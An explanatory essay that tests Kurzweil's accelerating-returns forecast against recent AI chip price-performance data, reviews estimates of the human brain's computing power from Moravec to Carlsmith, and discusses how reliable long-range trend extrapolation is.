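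KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced a public debate between the two men at a conference that year. Kurzweil's chart tracks speed per dollar, so slower growth in Intel's transistor counts does not refute it.

Tuomi's points about dating and selection are stronger. Kurzweil chose 49 famous machines. His sources for the 2005 chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include several chronologies of computer history, which tend to record landmarks.

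Tuomi also had a different explanation for the rapid progress. Chipmakers could sell almost anything they produced, and the microprocessor let them leave much of the difficult design work to the companies that built systems and wrote software. Growth that depends on these conditions could slow when they change, even if computers keep getting better at designing computers.

### Testing the formula

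The formula, now two decades old, predicts 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000 for the start of 2026. In Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, the average AI chip bought in late 2025 delivered 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by eight to convert to 8-bit operations gives about 1.8 × 10^14 per second per $1,000, or about one six-hundredth of the forecast.

The comparison is fairer if it adjusts for inflation and uses the best chip. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and if these are dollars from about 2000, each was worth about $1.90 at the end of 2025. He also plotted the best machines of their day, and the best chip in Epoch AI's data is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar.

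| Chip and dollars | 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall | Year the formula reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2025 dollars | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630-fold | 2017 |
| Average, 2000 dollars | 3.3 × 10^14 | 330-fold | 2018 |
| Best, 2025 dollars | 4.5 × 10^14 | 250-fold | 2019 |
| Best, 2000 dollars | 8.5 × 10^14 | 130-fold | 2020 |

With both adjustments, the formula still gives a figure about 130 times too high. Even that comparison favours Kurzweil, because it counts 8-bit operations at peak speed, leaves out the rest of the computer, and uses only Google's procurement cost as the price of the TPU v6e.

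An error of this size is easy to overlook on Kurzweil's kind of chart. The result of his formula rises by 31 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2049, so on a chart 15 centimetres tall, a hundredfold error is one centimetre. The curve is also so steep that the dot for the best chip is only about six years to its right, on an axis that covers 150 years.

Without acceleration, Kurzweil's forecast is further off for later dates. If the best chips keep improving at Epoch AI's rate, doubling every 1.7 years, they would reach 10^16 around 2032, about nine years later than he predicted. They would reach 10^26 in the late 2080s, about four decades late. Most of that longer delay would come from the lack of acceleration rather than from how far chips are behind his forecast today.

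### A forecast from 2023

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, defended the claim of super-exponential growth after Epoch AI and others had reported doubling times of two to three years. Its author argued that studies of short periods capture only one technology, such as GPUs, on the flattening part of its S-curve. Ordinary exponential growth would make computation about ten times cheaper by 2030, while super-exponential growth would make it closer to 1,000 times cheaper.

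The author added one new machine to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, and judged that the trend had held. The card cost $270 and performed 21.4 trillion operations per second, or 7.9 × 10^13 per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives about 1.9 × 10^16 for late 2023, so even after adjusting for inflation, the card delivered less than a hundredth of the predicted computing power per dollar. The author had fitted the new curve by eye to Kurzweil's drawn curve, so the fit is not evidence that actual machines follow it.

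The thousandfold figure was also rough. Kurzweil's formula rises about 260-fold between 2023 and 2030, but a machine starting at the RX 7600's level would need to improve about 35,000-fold to match the formula by 2030.

Commenters also objected to a table that mixed different kinds of speed. It listed 82.6 trillion operations per second as the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, but that was its speed on ordinary arithmetic. For the H100, it gave the speed when the chip can skip half of the numbers in each calculation, which doubles its rated speed. Using the standard 8-bit speed of each chip's matrix units reverses the ranking.

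| Chip | Price | Per $1,000 in the post | Per $1,000, standard 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $1,600 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 4.1 × 10^14 |
| TPU v5e | $4,730 (estimated) | 8.3 × 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^13 |
| H100 | $30,603 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^13 |

The correction strengthens Kurzweil's case for 2023, since the RTX 4090 fell short of his formula by a factor of only about 26 after inflation, but it weakens his case for the years since. By the start of 2026, the best chip in Epoch AI's data offered 9 percent more computing power per dollar than the RTX 4090 had, while the formula had risen almost sixfold. Epoch AI's data do not include gaming cards, however, so a better-value chip may have been on sale.

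A former chip designer pointed out that progress seemed to be slowing. In Wikipedia's table of the cheapest computing available, the first three hundredfold gains after 1997 took six, nine and eleven years, which correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. The table is not very reliable, as AI Impacts found with an earlier version, but it does not support the claim that progress is accelerating.

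The author replied that prices could fall even if chips stopped getting faster, because manufacturers would become more efficient. Another commenter thought that Nvidia's margins alone left room for a tenfold price cut. The chip designer answered that AMD, which made the best-value card in the post, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023, so it could hardly cut its prices. Cutting a company's margin also lowers prices only once.

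The author claimed that anyone who used an exponential trend for a ten-year forecast in the past century would have been consistently too pessimistic. One commenter asked for a backtest, in which a forecast is fitted to early data and compared with what happened later. Nordhaus's growth rates allow a rough check. A forecaster who assumed that each decade would match the one before would have been too optimistic in 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995, by factors of between 1.3 and 4.4, and too pessimistic in 1985, by a factor of nearly 200. The claim is therefore wrong as a general rule, but the one very large error was too pessimistic.

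Two years of results are closer to the ordinary exponential. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Steady growth toward a tenfold gain in seven years would have produced a 1.9-fold rise by then, and steady growth toward a 1,000-fold gain would have produced a 7.2-fold rise. If growth continued at 49 percent a year, the gain over the seven years would be about 16-fold. To reach 1,000-fold by the end of 2030, performance per dollar would now have to more than triple every year, but rental prices for AI chips rose in 2026.

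### Kurzweil's later chart

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) includes a new version of his chart, which covers 1939 to 2023 and shows the best price-performance achieved, in computations per second per 2023 dollar. He now describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. He still calls the process the law of accelerating returns, but explains it as information technologies becoming exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier. That kind of feedback gives ordinary exponential growth in his 2005 equations.

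The gains he reports can be used to check for acceleration. Two come from the book, and the longest comes from a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), in which he compared a 1939 relay computer with a current Nvidia chip.

| Period | Gain Kurzweil reports | Average doubling time | Gain by his 2005 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–2025 | 75 quadrillion-fold | 18 months | 1.1 quintillion-fold |
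| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion-fold | 18 months | 71 billion-fold |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months | 220,000-fold |

His formula implies that the doubling time fell from two and a half years in 1939 to eleven months in 2023. In his later figures, the doubling time stays at about a year and a half for most of that period, with at most a slight improvement recently. From 2005 to 2023, the period used to test his forecast, price-performance grew one-twentieth as much as the formula predicted.

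The new chart begins in 1939, so it leaves out the decades of slow progress that gave the old chart much of its curve. Kurzweil notes that rough figures for earlier machines extend the trend back to the 1880s, but does not claim that they lie on the same straight line.

*Halfway to the Singularity* reports that Kurzweil's data end with Google's TPU v5e and that in 2023 they were two orders of magnitude below the 10^16 he had forecast. Google rented out this chip instead of selling it at retail, so its purchase price has to be estimated from the hourly rent and assumed hours of use. The LessWrong author partly used this method to estimate a price of $4,730. Assuming twice as many hours would double the price and halve the chip's price-performance. That uncertainty is small next to a hundredfold shortfall but large enough to hide or create a year or more of apparent acceleration at the end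 of the chart.

*Halfway to the Singularity* also observes that the 2024 book gives no new numerical forecasts of price-performance. The essay's estimate for 2045 is at most 10^19 operations per second per $1,000, with 10^15 or 10^16 much more likely. Kurzweil's formula gives about 2.4 × 10^24 for that year.

### Could a new technology restore the curve?

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that the shortfall is temporary. If AI chips are on the flattening part of their S-curve, price-performance should fall behind until the next technology arrives and then catch up. Something similar happened in Nordhaus's data after 1985, when the fastest decade on record followed a slow one. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* suggests analog chips, which calculate inside their own memory, as a possible next technology.

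The feedback between computers and computer design could also become stronger. Kurzweil's equations leave out human engineers, who did most of the design work in the twentieth century. If AI systems take over most of that work, the equations may fit future progress better than they fit past progress. The former chip designer on LessWrong expected AI to make real contributions to chip design by 2030, but only enough to keep progress from falling much below an ordinary exponential.

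These are reasons to allow for faster growth, but they do not make the formula accurate, because the values it predicts keep rising in the meantime. To match it by 2030, chips would have to improve about 3,300-fold in four years over the best of early 2026, or more than sevenfold every year. Nothing in the record since 1939 comes close, and the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data brought a gain of about 2.1-fold a year.

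The reply is also hard to test unless its supporters decide in advance what counts as a new technology and how long it may take to arrive. If any new type of chip qualifies, with no deadline, no shortfall could count against the theory. Continued exponential growth would not settle the matter either, since a series of S-curves can add up to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

A fair test would use one number format and the prices that outside buyers pay. Otherwise, gains from narrower numbers or lower margins could be mistaken for a new technology. The results would support Kurzweil if price-performance more than doubled every year for longer than one generation of chips, and then doubled even faster. The formula currently predicts 2.2-fold growth a year. If the best chips improve by 49 percent a year, the shortfall will grow from about 130-fold at the start of 2026 to about 670-fold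 at the start of 2030.

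## Comparing computers with the human brain

A chip's specification sheet lists how many operations the chip can perform per second, but forecasters who want to know when computers will match the human brain have to estimate the brain's computing power indirectly. Neuroscientists have not agreed on what would count as an operation in a brain, and forecasters' estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second.

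Carlsmith reviews many of these estimates and adds his own in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He is a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a neuron's fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other cells, and releases chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. If that voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike. Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10^14 and 10^15. Synapses differ in strength, and many researchers treat changes in strength as the main way the brain learns.

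Even complete recordings of this activity might not show what the brain is computing. Carlsmith describes a test in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter every signal. They found interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

### What "match" can mean

The most demanding way to match a brain is to copy its physical workings, which researchers call emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain. An emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

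Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory, or report that there was none.

Reproducing what each part of the brain does may be enough. A robot's vision program can detect edges, as the eye does, without modelling individual cells. A forecaster interested in AI may only require a computer that can perform the same tasks as a person, by any method. Carlsmith takes this approach, and his examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week.

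He compares his project to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, though a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is sufficient, but it cannot easily show that a smaller amount would not be.

### Scaling up from the retina

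Moravec started from the part of the nervous system that he thought engineers could already imitate. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion and sends the results down a million nerve fibres about ten times a second. Robot vision programs did similar work, so he used them to convert nerve tissue into computing speed:

- One edge or motion detection takes about 100 computer instructions.
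- A million detections take 100 million instructions.
- Repeating them ten times a second takes 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that equal volumes of nerve tissue do equal amounts of computing. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion. Scaling by neurons instead of volume multiplies the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000, which gives 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of the estimate by volume. The two estimates are 6.6 doublings apart, and the method provides no way to tell which scaling is right.

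The computing power needed to imitate the retina itself is also uncertain. Some neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells use 10 million FLOP/s or more per cell. If each of the million output cells needed its own such network, the retina would take 10^13 FLOP/s, about 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence. They reproduce the exact responses of cells, which may be far more than a robot needs to see.

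Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue as one of two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and it played about as well as Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no measurement of that share, so almost any result could have seemed plausible.

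His other check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate of the brain's speed, which was the usual ratio in computers at the time. But computers have that ratio because of what customers want to buy, so the match is weak evidence of how fast a brain computes.

### Counting connections

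Kurzweil's first estimate came from multiplying three numbers. He took 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil's rate is much too high for an average. It matches the five milliseconds that a connection needs to reset, according to his 2005 book, so it describes connections working constantly at top speed. Carlsmith cites Peter Lennie's analysis of the energy that spikes use, which found that neurons firing an average of 1.8 times a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 times a second, more than the whole body. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's calculation gives 10^14, the same as Moravec's estimate.

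By 2005 Kurzweil also had estimates based on function. One, from research on how the brain locates sounds, was 10^14 calculations per second. Another used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain involved in movement. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which scales to 10^15 for 100 billion neurons.

The cerebellum is a poor sample, though. It holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, and most of them have comparatively few synapses. A per-neuron figure from the cerebellum could easily be too low for the rest of the brain. Kurzweil based his dates on a value of 10^16, which is 10 to 100 times higher than either of these results.

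*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also contains a more detailed estimate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* allows 1,000 calculations each time a signal crosses a connection, to capture the complicated ways in which signals interact inside a neuron:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations = 10^19

Many other researchers have estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying its number of synapses by firing rates. Carlsmith found results from 10^12 to 10^17, with most of the variation coming from different figures for these two quantities. The estimates all assume that counting signals at synapses is the right way to measure the brain's computing. If it isn't, their rough agreement is not evidence that any of them is correct.

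*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) applies the same method to insects. Assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second, it estimates 10^9 FLOP/s for a fruit fly and 10^10 for a honeybee. For a human brain with 10^11 neurons, the same assumptions would give 10^15 FLOP/s. The author warns that the method leaves out any computation inside neurons and that models this simple are almost certainly unrealistic.

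### Emulating the brain in detail

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate the brain at many levels of detail, rather than giving a single estimate. The table shows some of their levels, as Carlsmith reports them.

| What the computer models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
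| The metabolome (small molecules in cells) | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30, probably because they leave out the most extreme level. Even the estimates that look plausible are rough. Carlsmith points out that the method used elsewhere in the roadmap would give 10^19 for spiking neurons, not the listed 10^18.

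In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the level of detail needed to emulate a brain to lie between spiking neurons and the metabolome. Even within that range, estimates of the computing power required differ by seven orders of magnitude. If price-performance doubled every 2.2 years, it would take 51 years to improve by that much.

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates of the computation needed to run two simplified models of a neuron. In the simpler model, the neuron adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires at a threshold. This takes about 4 to 40 floating-point operations per millisecond of the neuron's activity. The more detailed model divides the neuron into five compartments and calculates how electrically charged atoms flow through each compartment's membrane. It takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations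 per millisecond for each compartment.

With either model, a worm or fly brain would run on a single modern GPU and a mouse brain on a fairly small cluster. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but existing systems such as xAI's Colossus are large enough. Colossus has 100,000 H100s, with a combined peak speed of about 10^20 16-bit operations per second. Another team has already used 14,000 GPUs for a simplified model at the scale of the human brain.

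These models leave out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. A brain emulated this way could not form new memories. On the other hand, the estimates assume that the computer updates every synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, but current GPU software rarely supports this.

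Lack of data is a bigger obstacle than computing speed. No method has simultaneously recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal. The cost of mapping a neuron's connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

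Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away. The Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith asked which details of the brain a computer would need to reproduce to perform the brain's tasks. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out everything else. He calls this the mechanistic method, and he separately estimates the computation needed for transmitting signals at synapses, for determining whether each neuron fires, and for learning.

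| Process | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10^14 synapses × 0.1 = 10^13 | 10^15 synapses × 1 = 10^15 |
| Transmission | 1 FLOP per spike: 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 FLOPs per spike: 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Firing decisions, for 10^11 neurons | 100 FLOP/s per neuron: 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron: 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Learning | Under 1 FLOP per spike: below 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 FLOPs per spike: 10^17 FLOP/s |

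One operation per spike is enough if the model only needs to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure covers one researcher's estimate that it takes 40 operations to model how a spike's effect builds up and fades over 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for other complications.

The low figure for firing decisions assumes one very simple operation, similar to those in artificial neural networks, every 10 milliseconds. The high figure assumes the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, which takes 120 operations for each tenth of a millisecond. Carlsmith suspects that the model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

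He does not expect the brain's other signals to add much. Many of them spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells. For example, a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptides, which are large signalling molecules. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. These are reasonable grounds for his guess, but the other signals could still add something important.

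His overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. It depends heavily on his choice to count operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, because most synapses are silent most of the time. Updating all of them every millisecond would take at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before any allowance for more complicated synapses.

### How complicated is one neuron?

Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions. These branches receive most of a neuron's signals and can combine them in complicated ways before they reach the cell body.

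The branching shape of dendrites may limit how much computation they add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding the inputs takes 1,000 operations, and deciding the output might take 10 more. If ten branches each process 100 inputs and pass on a result, the total rises from 1,010 operations to only 1,120. A tree cannot have more such steps than it has inputs, so by this count dendrites multiply the number of operations by 11 at most. But if a computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not any spikes arrive, 100 or 1,000 branches could multiply the total by roughly 100 or 1,000.

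A 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues suggests that matching the brain would take much more computing power. They trained neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. To predict its spikes to the millisecond, they needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

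With the effects of one type of receptor removed from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from that receptor, so a single biological detail can change the estimate substantially.

The brain may need less computing power than the estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s. A smaller network might predict the spikes equally well, and the brain's tasks may not depend on the exact timing of every spike. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane cannot do everything a supercomputer can.

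He also shows how badly the mechanistic method could overestimate the speed of a machine that nobody understands. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. An investigator who assumed one operation per transistor per cycle would estimate its speed at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its actual speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of 200,000, or nearly 18 doublings.

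Reproducing what the brain does could similarly take less computation than simulating every neuron. About ten variables can often describe the recorded activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity. A computer is far more reliable, so it might need to represent each quantity only once.

### Energy and communication

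Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, that is 3.0 × 10^−21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so:

20 / (3.0 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second, at most

Carlsmith quotes a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 from a 2016 paper by Sandberg, who used 1.3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. That energy is less than half of what the formula gives, but the difference is little more than one doubling.

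The limit applies only to operations that erase information. It also limits what the brain itself does, not what a computer would need to imitate it, and imitating even a simple physical process can take a great deal of arithmetic. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he thinks a computer is unlikely to need more operations than the limit.

AI Impacts compared brains with computers by traversed edges per second, a measure of communication. According to Carlsmith's review, it estimated that signals in the brain cross 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 connections each second. The computers it examined performed about 1.7 billion traversed edges per second for every trillion FLOP/s. If the same ratio held for the brain, the brain would be equivalent to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

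AI Impacts' range for traversed edges is exactly the product of its figures for synapses (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) and firing rates (0.1 to 2 per second). The traversed-edges method therefore starts from the same count of spikes as the mechanistic method, and its result is higher only because of how computers are built, so it does not independently support the higher estimates.

The conversion also becomes outdated quickly. Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the speed of communication between chips, so a newer set of computers would traverse fewer edges per floating-point operation, and the same brain would be assigned a higher FLOP/s figure. Comparing traversed edges directly avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure what a price-performance chart plots.

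Taking all the methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance, given suitable software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10 percent. These are personal judgements, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. Still, his numbers are more useful than a single threshold because they show how wide the uncertainty is.

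### From a threshold to a date

A forecaster can turn any of these estimates into a date by counting the doublings needed to reach it from what the budget buys today. By Epoch AI's average for late 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second at 16-bit precision. To reach 10^16, price-performance has to rise 111-fold, which takes 6.8 doublings, or 15 years if it doubles every 2.2 years.

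The table shows how long it would take, starting from late 2025, to reach several thresholds. It assumes a doubling time of either 2.2 years, in line with GPUs between 2006 and 2021, or 1.7 years, Epoch AI's more recent estimate.

| Threshold (operations per second) | $1,000, doubling in 2.2 years | $1,000, doubling in 1.7 years | $30,000, doubling in 2.2 years | $30,000, doubling in 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
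| 10^14 (scaling from the retina) | 4 months | 3 months | Already reached | Already reached |
| 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 8 years | 6 years | Already reached | Already reached |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil's functional figure) | 15 years | 12 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10^17 (top of the mechanistic range) | 22 years | 17 years | 11 years | 9 years |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil's detailed figure) | 37 years | 28 years | 26 years | 20 years |
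| 10^21 (under 10% chance that more is necessary) | 51 years | 40 years | 41 years | 31 years |

The estimate of when $1,000 will buy as much computing power as the brain has depends most on the threshold chosen. The low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10^13 FLOP/s, was within that budget by about 2020, when a V100 with ten times that speed cost about $10,000. The high end is still 17 to 22 years away.

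All of these waits are based on the chip's peak speed and its price alone. If programs reach 40 percent of peak speed, each date comes 1.3 doublings later, or about three years at the slower rate. Using 8-bit numbers would make each date one doubling earlier. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are enough, because several studies suggest that the strength of a synapse holds about five bits of information or fewer.

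### Why $1,000?

Moravec thought nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. He suggested about $1,000 for the "brain", but his argument supports a much higher price.

Nordhaus's data for the early 2000s imply a wage of about $16.60 an hour. A machine that runs 8,000 hours a year for four years works 32,000 hours, and the same hours of human work would cost about $530,000. If the machine did the work equally well, an employer could pay several hundred times Moravec's price for it and still save money, depending on electricity and other running costs. A budget of $530,000 makes every projected date 15 to 20 years earlier, which is the time nine doublings take.

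A company that only wants to show that something is possible can spend much more than $1,000. At $26,000 each, the 100,000 H100s in a cluster like Colossus cost $2.6 billion, and their combined peak speed exceeds every threshold in the table except 10^21. For most of these thresholds, the $1,000 date marks when matching the brain's estimated speed becomes cheap, decades after it first becomes possible.

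### What equal capacity would show

Both Moravec and Kurzweil knew that a fast enough computer would not be intelligent by itself. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil as saying that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models would soon follow the data. AI Impacts points out that he never compared, in years, the pace of this research with the pace of hardware, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time.

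The worm *C. elegans* suggests how long the software could take. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, imitating the worm would take 0.3 MIPS, less than the original Macintosh offered in 1984. Even simulating the neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take only about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one AI chip can do.

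In 2020, Carlsmith knew of no simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues found that by 2025 models reproduced specific behaviours. Computers had been powerful enough for four decades, but that had not made up for missing measurements of how the neurons work. The comparison is not entirely fair to AI forecasters, because many more companies would pay for a digital engineer than for a digital worm.

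A system must also be trained, which can take far more computation than using it once. ResNet-152, a network that recognises images, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Moravec foresaw part of this, expecting manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, then copy the results into every machine. A forecast based on the cost of running a brain-sized system is therefore weak evidence of when somebody could afford to create one. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, later built a forecasting model around the cost of training.

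Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10^14 operations per second and its memory at 10^14 bytes. One H100 is nearly ten times as fast, but it would take 1,250 H100s to hold that many bytes.

Matching the brain's speed might not be enough to match its abilities, and it might also be unnecessary. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report 2025), modern AI systems have fundamentally different designs from brains, despite sharing some terminology. Deep Blue reached Kasparov's level by examining far more positions than any human player could. A system could need more or less computation than the brain for the same task, depending on how good its methods are.

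In his 2005 book, Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would add 10^26 calculations per second annually, as much as he estimated for all human brains together. But he did not expect the singularity, his term for a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, until the mid-2040s, when yearly production would be a billion times greater. AI Impacts found no clear reason why the transformation should require that particular multiple.

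Estimating the brain's computing power is still useful because the brain is the only system known to perform all of these tasks. Without it, forecasters would have no evidence of how much computation general intelligence takes. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the estimate also gives some evidence of the minimum computation those tasks require.

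An estimate of the brain's computing power can help show whether hardware speed is what keeps computers from matching the brain, though it cannot show when they will. If 10^15 operations per second are enough, a few AI chips have the necessary speed, and the remaining problems are memory, training and software. If the brain's tasks really require 10^21, even 100,000 H100s fall short by a factor of ten, and cheaper computation still matters a great deal.

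## How far a trend can be carried forward

Some of the brain thresholds in the last section are 40 or 50 years away if price-performance keeps doubling at its present pace. Backtests give some idea of how reliable that kind of assumption is.

In Nordhaus's data, a forecaster who extended the growth rate of the previous ten years would have made the largest error in 1985, expecting a 9-fold gain by 1995 when the gain in the series was about 1,700-fold.

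Applied in 2005, the same method would instead have overestimated the gain. Nordhaus's rate for the years after 1995 implies a 440-fold gain between 2005 and 2015, while the rates Coyle and Hampton measured give about 8-fold for CPUs and 26-fold for GPUs.

This second comparison combines series that Coyle and Hampton warn are not directly comparable. Nordhaus measured the cost of computing on whole machines, while Coyle and Hampton divided benchmark scores by chip prices. Using only their CPU series is a cleaner test. Extending its 2000–05 rate gives an 89-fold gain by 2015, which is still far too high.

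| Year of forecast | Growth rate extended | Predicted ten-year gain | Measured gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Nordhaus, 1975–85 | 9-fold | 1,700-fold | Nearly 200 times too low |
| 2005 | Nordhaus, 1995–2006 | 440-fold | 8-fold (CPUs) | 55 times too high |
| 2005 | Nordhaus, 1995–2006 | 440-fold | 26-fold (GPUs) | 17 times too high |
| 2005 | Coyle and Hampton, 2000–05 | 89-fold | 8-fold (CPUs) | 11 times too high |

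After 1985, a gain that would have taken ten years at the trend rate took three. After 2005, CPUs took ten years to make a gain that would have taken three and a half at Nordhaus's rate. Because these errors are in opposite directions, a forecaster can't correct for them by always assuming faster or slower progress than the trend.

### How forecast errors grow

Two backtests are too few to show how large an error to expect. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran thousands of them on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. They modelled the cost of each as a random walk with drift:

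*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, and *μ* is its average yearly change (the drift), which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The last term is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks last in this model, so if a shortage raises the cost by 20 percent this year, next year's change starts from the higher level. In an ordinary regression, a shock affects only its own year, and the cost then returns to the trend line.

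The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for each year ahead. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error is roughly:

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the expected forecast error comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows with every year of the forecast but shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record, and the second is larger for longer forecasts.

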